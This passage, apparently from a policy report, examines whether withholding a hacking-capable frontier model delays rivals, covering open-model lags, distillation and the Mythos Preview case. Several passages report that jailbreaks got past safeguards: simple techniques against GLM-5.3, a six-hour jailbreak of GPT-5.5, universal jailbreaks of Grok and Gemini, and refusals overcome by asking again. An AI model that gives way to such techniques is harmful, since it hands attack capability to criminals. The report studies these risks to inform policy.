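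An attacker could partly make up for a weaker model by running it more times, since open models are cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $850 could afford 10 runs with Opus, 18 with GLM-5.2 or more than 700 with DeepSeek. On narrow tasks that both models in a comparison always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek. But extra runs help only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls.

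### Five lags for one model

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. It agreed with AISI that the model matched Opus 4.6 in hacking, but found that overall it matched only the older GPT-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). yaroslavvb used a different general index and found a much shorter lag (*How far behind is open-source AI?*, 2026).

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag at release |
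|---|---|---|
| General index used by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6.1 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 6.7 months |

CAISI uses a method from exam design called item response theory. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

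*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so it can compare models even if they took different tests. On its published scale, a model 400 points stronger has ten times the odds of success, so a 50% chance becomes 91%. CAISI fitted hacking separately from overall ability, and GLM-5.2 did better in hacking than overall.

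The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. When CAISI gave it an unpublished test that involved rewriting programs in another language, it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do this more than closed ones. If so, public tests probably understate the lag.

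### GLM-5.3 and the model Anthropic withheld

These lags all measure the age of closed models that open ones have already matched, but a developer deciding whether to restrict its newest model needs to know how long that model will stay unmatched. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind Opus 4.6 in hacking but still far behind Mythos Preview. CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57% and GLM-5.2 at 21% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would make the same jump as Mythos Preview.

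Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai scored it at 54% on ExploitBench, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI and Z.ai may have run the test differently, but their scores for GLM-5.2 were close, so GLM-5.3 probably came close to Mythos Preview on this test. GLM-5.3's weights came out on 28 August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic, concluded that models with similar hacking abilities "have now arrived".

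Matching Mythos Preview took less time than the usual lags would suggest. Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, so an open model four to seven months behind that trend would have needed 11 to 14 months to match it. This is only one case, but it suggests that an unusually large jump does not necessarily give a developer an unusually long lead.

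Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3 does not show that open models had fallen further behind since AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2. It looks longer because Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, counted back from October, almost two months after GLM-5.3 became available. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, between GPT-5.4 (157), released on 5 March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released on 23 April. Counted from the day its weights came out, the lag was therefore between 4.2 and 5.8 months, which is within AISI's range. The tests also differ, since Epoch AI's index mostly measures how well a model can write attacks on known flaws.

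GLM-5.3 was weaker at complete attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it trailed the leading models. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had found the previous version strongest on short, self-contained tasks, much as AISI did.

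### No measured lag in biology

No one seems to have published an estimate, in months, of how far open models trail in biology, the field that prompted Anthropic's designation of Claude Opus 4. AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. CAISI checked how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on both hacking and biology and judged it a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The article gives no exact figure.

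OpenAI's study of gpt-oss gives a rough idea of how long a rival might take. After extra training, that open-weight model scored about the same as OpenAI's closed o3 on SecureBio's tests, less than four months after o3 came out. But OpenAI made both models and used its own training methods, so a rival might well have needed longer.

The hacking figures are a poor guide to how far open models lag in biology. A program can check at once whether an attack on software works, so developers can quickly train and test a model on hacking. Checking whether a model gives practical help in a laboratory takes much longer. Open models might therefore be further behind in biology than in hacking, but nobody has measured this well enough to say.

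### How well rivals protect their models

The premise that rivals' models have weaker safeguards is well supported for the leading Chinese open models. When SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

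In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests with a plainly malicious purpose, and well-known jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat refusals) hardly helped. But it never refused during ten longer tasks that asked it to build working attacks without stating a malicious purpose, so its refusals offer little protection against an attacker who leaves out the motive. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

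These tests understate how easily people can misuse open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Better refusals would mostly hinder people who lack the skill to do this or to find a version someone else has retrained.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Fasano and colleagues then found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but two independent groups had found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2.

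Closed rivals vary more. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developers can fix such faults once they learn of them, but until they do, a dangerous user may not have to wait for an open-weight model.

### From test scores to real attacks

An open model that matches a restricted one on tests does not immediately cause the same harm. Running GLM-5.3 requires at least 217 GB of memory, according to KIberblick, so most amateurs would have to rent a server or rely on a company that hosts the model. An attacker also needs more than code that exploits a flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for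 about $1,000 each, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in early October that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. After companies disclosed a wave of critical software flaws later that month, he largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) but admitted he was nervous about it. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because defenders also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. A few weeks without visible harm are weak evidence too, since criminals need time to learn a new tool and victims may not notice a break-in for months.

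### When the clock starts

Published estimates of the lag usually count from the day the leader releases its model, but the leader has had the model for longer. If a company tests a model for two months before release and an open rival matches it five months after release, the company's lead was seven months. Rivals also have unreleased models, so an open model's release date can make its developer look further behind than it is. When a company is deciding whether to withhold a finished model, the useful starting point is the day it would otherwise have released the model.

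Every measured lag also depends on what the leaders released. Most of these closed models were on sale while rivals were catching up, so the rivals could study them and perhaps train on their outputs (distillation). A model that nobody outside its developer could use might take longer to match. Mythos Preview does not test this well, because Anthropic shared it with selected partners and put another strong model, Claude Fable 5, on sale in June, two months before GLM-5.3 appeared.

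## How much of rivals' capability is derived from the leader

If rivals caught up faster by training on the leaders' outputs, the leaders' own releases partly caused that speed. A leader then can't simply cite how quickly its rivals caught up as proof that holding back would achieve nothing.

### The lag without the leader's help

Suppose a rival can match a dangerous model five months after its release by training on the model's outputs, but would need nine months without them. Withholding the model would then keep the ability off the market for nine months, though an observer who sees only the five-month lag would estimate five. With the earlier invented danger of 10 in 1,000 per year, withholding the model for a year would lower that year's chance of an attack by 7.5 in 1,000, while the observer would estimate 4.2.

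More generally, if the leader's outputs save a rival a share *f* of the time it would otherwise need, and the observed lag is *L*, the lag without them is

*L*/(1 − *f*)

If a rival's observed lag is five months and using the leader's outputs cut its catch-up time by a tenth, its lag without them would have been about half a month longer. A cut of a quarter would mean a lag 1.7 months longer. For the lag to have been four months longer, the outputs must have cut the rival's catch-up time by 44%.

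Selling the leader's model can raise the risk of an attack even if the model has good safeguards. Suppose the safeguards are so strong that the model itself adds no risk. If the rival still learns the dangerous ability from it, an unprotected version arrives after five months instead of nine, and the sale adds 3.3 in 1,000 to that year's chance of an attack.

The moral argument also changes if a rival learns from the leading developer's model. In Bernard Williams's story about George, the chemist who would take the job if George refused already had the skills to do it, whereas the leading developer is helping to train the rival that would replace it.

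### What distillation passes on

Distillation trains a weaker "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". In the original technique, the student learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities. If the teacher gives a 70% chance that the next word is "rises" and a 30% chance that it is "falls", the student learns both numbers. Nathan Lambert's Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that this is impossible with most closed models because customers receive only the text. Developers who distil a competitor's model therefore collect its written answers and train their own model to predict them.

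Rivals don't always need many of a leading model's answers to train their own. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model, then trained a model from the Chinese company Alibaba on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

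An early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), found that training open models on a stronger model's answers improved their style and their ability to follow instructions, but did little for factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. The people hired to compare the answers had trouble telling the difference, so the imitations looked better than they were. The paper concluded that a company could protect its lead by building a better base model (the model before its final stage of training), but that a competitor with an equally good base model could easily copy the finished product's behaviour.

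Reasoning models weakened the reassuring part of that conclusion. They write out their working before they answer, and a student model can learn from the steps as well as the result. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment with a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, which solved under 1% of a set of school-level maths problems before training. Training on questions and answers alone raised this to 3%, while training on the working of three commercial models raised it to 52–55%. The advantage was much smaller on a harder set of maths problems, where the student reached 11% with answers alone and 12–16% with the working.

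The three teachers came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the choice of teacher made almost no difference on the easier problems. The student had probably learned mainly to work step by step, which any competent teacher could show it. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that distillation helped on most tasks. But it hardly helped on three logic tasks, and stronger teachers gave no consistent advantage on those.

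The size of the student model also matters. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (varied maths problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
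| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but did not do much better than guessing on the four-option science questions. OpenAI's "mini" models also tend to recall facts poorly. The 2023 finding about factual accuracy therefore still seems to hold to some extent. This matters for biology because an amateur would need a model that knows a great deal.

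### From computing saved to months saved

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much computing distillation saves. The R1 results suggest that distillation reduces the computing needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. Single benchmarks exaggerate the saving, so Epoch AI also looked at broader comparisons. It guessed that a developer could reduce its computing several-fold overall, though it calls the evidence patchy. It doubts that distillation could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing, which is roughly what many Chinese companies face.

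A saving in computing can be converted very roughly into time. Suppose that the computing needed to reach a given level falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. A developer that needs *k* times more computing than it has must then wait about

12 × ln *k* / ln 3 months

Distillation would save such a developer 4.4 months if it cut the requirement by a factor of 1.5, and a year if it cut it by a factor of 3. These figures are probably too high, because they hold only if the developer can't buy more computing and distillation helps with every stage of training.

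Most of a rival's capability doesn't come from the leader, according to people who train models. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today* that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is most useful for giving a model its initial reasoning habits, especially in a field that is new to the developer. The strongest model is often not the best source of those outputs. Most of the work comes afterwards, in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts many tasks and learns from its own successes and failures. Another model's attempts can't replace its own. Developers now put much more effort into this stage, so Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important.

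Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that outputs from the leading models give a student model an excellent start, but denies that they are the main cause of Chinese progress and doubts that losing them would slow it much. Neither writer measures the effect in months. If they are right, *f* is small and the observed lag is close to the true one.

### Other ways to learn from a leader

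Rivals also learn from research papers, from the leader's former employees, and from the news that something is possible. Epoch AI compares the effect of such news to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after one had shown it could be done. OpenAI's release of o1, the first reasoning model, had a similar effect. Several companies built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although little about it was public.

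A developer that restricts its model blocks these routes to different degrees.

| Route | What the rival gains | Effect of withholding the model |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Examples to train on | Stops it, unless trusted users leak outputs |
| Published methods | Instructions or hints | None, unless the developer also withholds the research |
| Proof of possibility | Confidence to invest in the same ability | None once the developer announces the ability |
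| Staff who move | Unpublished know-how | None |

Epoch AI doubts that copied methods and staff moves close much of the gap between rivals and leaders. The leaders also learn from their rivals by reading their papers and hiring their researchers. Even a rival that understood a new method on the day of release would have to run its own training, which might take three months.

If a developer announces a precautionary designation, the designation therefore limits what rivals can learn but doesn't stop them from learning altogether. For example, Anthropic's public account of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability gave rivals a target.

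### How much companies have collected

Distillation is legal, and American companies routinely use it on their own models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms forbid doing so without permission.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which reported that three Chinese companies had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic used network addresses and other technical records to attribute each campaign to a company with high confidence. The table converts Anthropic's exchange counts into tokens (words or parts of words), using Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

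| Company | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Coding and tool use |

Whether these amounts are large depends on the stage of training. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's report on one of its models, gives about 15 trillion tokens for a major stage of training, and Moonshot's exchanges with Claude would come to less than 0.6% of that. But developers use far less data to teach a model how to reason and answer. Lambert's own team used 20 billion tokens for this in Olmo 3, an open American model, so MiniMax may have collected several times as much as it needed for a comparable dataset. Lambert thinks the collected data could have meaningfully improved MiniMax's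 and Moonshot's models but had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's. However, Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, so even DeepSeek's collection was not obviously too small to matter.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently thought the newest outputs were worth having, but the switch doesn't show how much it gained from them.

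Anthropic also claims that Chinese companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. It inferred this from the scale of the collection rather than measuring it, and the claim supports the case for the chip export controls that the company has long favoured.

### The accusations of 2026 and the replies

The US government made a stronger claim in July, when White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable for its Kimi K3 model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, asked about his own company's models, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from them.

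Fable 5 is unlikely to have contributed much to Kimi K3 because of the timing. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, only 37 days after Fable 5 came out, and the US government had restricted Fable 5 for much of that time. Lambert concludes that Fable 5's outputs probably had no effect on Kimi K3 as training data, though they could help later models. Moonshot could still have trained Kimi K3 on outputs from older versions of Claude.

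In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency jointly accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American AI models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train two generations of Kimi. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they also accused Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, and judged that the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns.

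None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the agencies' claims, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the claims as an attack on China's development. China's Commerce Ministry had already answered the accusations over Kimi K3 in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry says that the United States has no evidence and applies a double standard, since many American companies have distilled Chinese models. It also points to the very short intervals between American and Chinese releases, which is a fair objection to claims that Chinese companies distilled the newest American model, but not to claims that they distilled earlier ones.

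Some evidence comes from people with less at stake. In its November investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Chinese government documents encouraged the technique without telling companies to use American models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* adds that research by Chinese academics has found that Chinese models were distilled from Western ones.

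There is therefore good evidence that Chinese developers collect and train on the outputs of American models. How much this helps them is disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Settling the question would require comparing a leading Chinese model with a version trained without American outputs, and nobody has published such a comparison.

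### Kimi K3's weakness in hacking

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was strong in general, scoring 13 points higher than the company's previous model on an index of general ability from Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester. But the British and American government institutes, AISI and CAISI, tested it together soon after its release and found that it was much worse at hacking than the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

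| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, tasks in which the model gained full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| "The Last Ones", average step reached out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes called the results preliminary, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability had a wide margin of error because it came from ExploitBench alone.

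The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the pattern. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 largely on Claude's answers, the model would have seen many examples of programming and general knowledge but few of hacking. The institutes tested the American models with their filters off, which revealed abilities that a distiller could hardly have accessed.

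This is plausible, but other Chinese models do not fit it well. If filters caused the weakness, a model that learned from Claude should do worse in hacking than in subjects Claude answers freely. GLM-5.2 did the opposite in CAISI's tests, matching Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking but not in ordinary software engineering. CAISI also found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was only a modest improvement over DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and in mathematics, which Anthropic has no reason to filter.

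A simpler explanation is that Kimi K3 was the usual few months behind, but American models had just made an unusually large jump in hacking, so an ordinary lag would make it look very weak on these tests. Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking than into the abilities its customers pay for, since training a model to develop attacks takes a lot of specialised reinforcement learning.

GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score while American filters were still in place, which is further evidence that the filters are not the main obstacle. Z.ai must either have developed the ability largely by itself or have combined general skills learned elsewhere with its own training.

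Even so, if The Decoder's suggestion is partly right, a developer that blocks dangerous answers would also keep them out of its competitors' training data. Anthropic's ASL-3 filters, for example, would protect against amateurs who use Claude and also slow the spread of dangerous knowledge to models without filters. The observed lag doesn't reflect this benefit, and the developer could get it without withdrawing its product. The benefit would be largest for specialised knowledge and smaller for hacking, which relies heavily on ordinary programming skill.

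### What restrictions on access can do

A developer can make distillation harder while still selling access to its model. Anthropic looks for unusual patterns of use, verifies some kinds of customers more strictly, shares warning signs with other companies, and is developing ways to make its models' outputs less useful for training. The three US agencies recommended similar measures. According to MeriTalk, they also advised companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect malicious distillation.

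Altering answers could harm honest customers. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 21,600 distillers and 9,760 honest customers. Almost a third of those receiving worse answers would be honest customers, and as The Next Web points out, they would have no way of knowing their answers had been altered.

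Developers can also hide a model's working and show only a summary or the final answer. *The Distillation Game* found that student models learned less from summaries than from the full working, and generally even less from answers alone. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing the full working of its Gemini models. But when the working is hidden, customers and outside researchers can no longer check how the model reached its answer.

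None of this is likely to stop distillation completely. Anthropic found that new accounts replaced those it banned. Lambert thinks fully blocking distillation is almost impossible while companies sell access to their models, and that restricting chips would do far more. Kratsios was more optimistic in April, arguing that distilled models may not keep up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

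Withholding the model, or giving it only to trusted partners, is more effective because rivals can collect far fewer of its outputs. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that this would be only a temporary setback for some Chinese companies. Independent companies would be hurt most, because large technology companies such as ByteDance have rich data of their own. A temporary setback is still enough if the developer is trying to give defenders a few more months.

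A bigger limitation for one developer acting alone is that its rivals can learn from other companies' models. The rival in the earlier example needs five months to catch up if it can learn from the leader's outputs and nine if it can't. If the leader withholds its model but another American company releases an equally good one six weeks later, the rival can learn from that one and catch up in about six and a half months. The leader's restraint then delays the rival by only a month and a half instead of four months. To get the full delay, the other company would have to hold back too. Open-weight models make this harder still, since Lambert thinks the best ones are now good enough for rivals to learn from instead of American models for some purposes.

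## What withholding a model has bought in practice

OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic held back an early Claude in 2022 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Each time, someone else released a comparable model within about eight months. The effect of each delay depended on how dangerous the model really was and how people used the time.

### GPT-2

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019, could continue a prompt with several plausible paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, though it had no proof that they would. It therefore released the model's four versions one at a time, starting with the smallest, so that it could look for misuse of each before releasing the next.

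| Date in 2019 | What became public | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Smallest version | 124 million |
| May | Second version | 355 million |
| 20 August | Third version | 774 million |
| 22 August | Independent copy of the largest version | 1.5 billion |
| 5 November | Largest version | 1.5 billion |

Two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, made the independent copy with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They published it six months after OpenAI's announcement and 75 days before OpenAI released the original.

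When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of news articles written by GPT-2. The largest version averaged 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, so a propagandist who had to use the smaller one would have lost very little credibility. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but considered it too inaccurate to rely on alone.

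For 75 days anyone could download the independent copy, which was much like the model OpenAI was still withholding, and no wave of machine-written propaganda followed. This is some evidence that the delay prevented little harm, probably because GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared. The staged release did let outside researchers study the smaller versions first, and OpenAI could have stopped releasing larger ones if the researchers had found serious misuse.

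### The Claude of 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it, according to the company's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). The company said it was more concerned about speeding up AI progress by showing what such models could do than about misuse. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic put Claude on sale the following March, saying the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

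If an early Claude would have set off the same rush of investment as ChatGPT, Anthropic's restraint postponed that rush by about half a year. But this estimate relies on the company's own account, and nobody can know whether an unknown start-up's chatbot would have become so popular. The case fits the substitution argument in one respect, because a single rival with a similar product was enough to end the delay. Anthropic also gave up the chance to be first in what became a very large market.

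### Claude Mythos Preview

There is much more evidence about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and withheld from general sale because of its hacking ability. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* reports that in Anthropic's tests the model turned flaws in Firefox into 181 working attacks, compared with two for the company's previous best model. About 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, got early access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic promised them $100 million in free use and donated $4 million, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #2*.

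| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | 0 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public | 16 |
| 30 April | AISI finds that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview | 23 |
| May | AISI tests a newer version of Mythos Preview, which pulls ahead | – |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends Glasswing to about 150 more organisations | 56 |
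| 9 June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 and puts Claude Fable 5 on general sale | 63 |
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | 143 |
| October | Companies disclose a wave of critical software flaws | – |

Anthropic has kept updating the restricted line since then. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported a new version in November.

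### How long the lead lasted

AISI first tested Mythos Preview in April. The model was the first to complete "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

GPT-5.5 then completed the same attack in two of ten attempts. On narrow expert-level tasks it succeeded 71.4% of the time, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a gap within the margin of error. Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was available to anyone. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* suggested that Anthropic's extra caution was unnecessary, or that Anthropic had restricted the model because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone.

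The comparison was partly misleading because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the version Glasswing's partners received. The newer version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts when AISI tested it, against three of ten for GPT-5.5. That difference alone is weak evidence that the newer version is better, because if two equally good models completed nine of twenty attempts between them, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time. But in three of ten attempts, the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no other model had completed.

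Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks. It estimated that the version of Mythos Preview given to partners was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead. The estimate mostly concerns attacks on known flaws, not the search for new ones. Anthropic's rivals could also beat the trend.

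By 23 June, OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber was outperforming Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 arrived 87 days after that prediction. In Anthropic's own comparison, reported in Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026), GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, the test on flaws in Chrome, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a harder set of 100 tasks, they scored 4% and 6% respectively, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both scored zero.

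Anthropic's restriction therefore delayed attackers by 16 days if GPT-5.5 was a good enough substitute, and by 143 days if they needed an open-weight model. AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request they tried. A skilled criminal might have done the same, at least until OpenAI updated the safeguards. AISI could not confirm that the final safeguards worked. But OpenAI could close the criminal's account, and GPT-5.5 was weaker than the model Anthropic was withholding. For attackers who wanted privacy or the strongest model, the delay was probably closer to 143 days.

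### Whether weaker models would have done

The security firm Aisle argued that attackers hardly needed Mythos Preview. It took several flaws Anthropic had showcased and found that smaller, cheaper public models could recognise them too. If Aisle is right, withholding Mythos Preview would have kept little from anyone able to run those models.

However, Aisle had first picked out the code that contained each flaw, which is much of the work of finding one. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of them faulty, and a small model always recognises the fault but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions. It would raise about 500 false alarms for one real flaw. At an hour each, checking them would take one person more than 12 weeks of full-time work. Schneier on Security notes that some models that find nearly every real bug also report plausible but nonexistent bugs in correct code. The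 essay criticises Anthropic for not disclosing in its announcement how often Mythos Preview raised false alarms.

Other evidence supports a milder version of Aisle's claim. Lawfare reported that Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, used older commercial and open-weight models to search for unknown flaws, with software organising the models' work. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had already checked their code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. But curl is an unusually hard test because people have examined its code so thoroughly.

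XBOW, a security company, found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6. But it found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws, while its advantage in finding them came mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

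This supports the case for withholding the model. Attackers need both skills, so restricting Mythos Preview denied them the one in which it was furthest ahead. Defenders mainly needed to find flaws, and they could make a good start on that with public models. But this also means that Glasswing's partners could have done some of their work without special access.

### What defenders found and fixed

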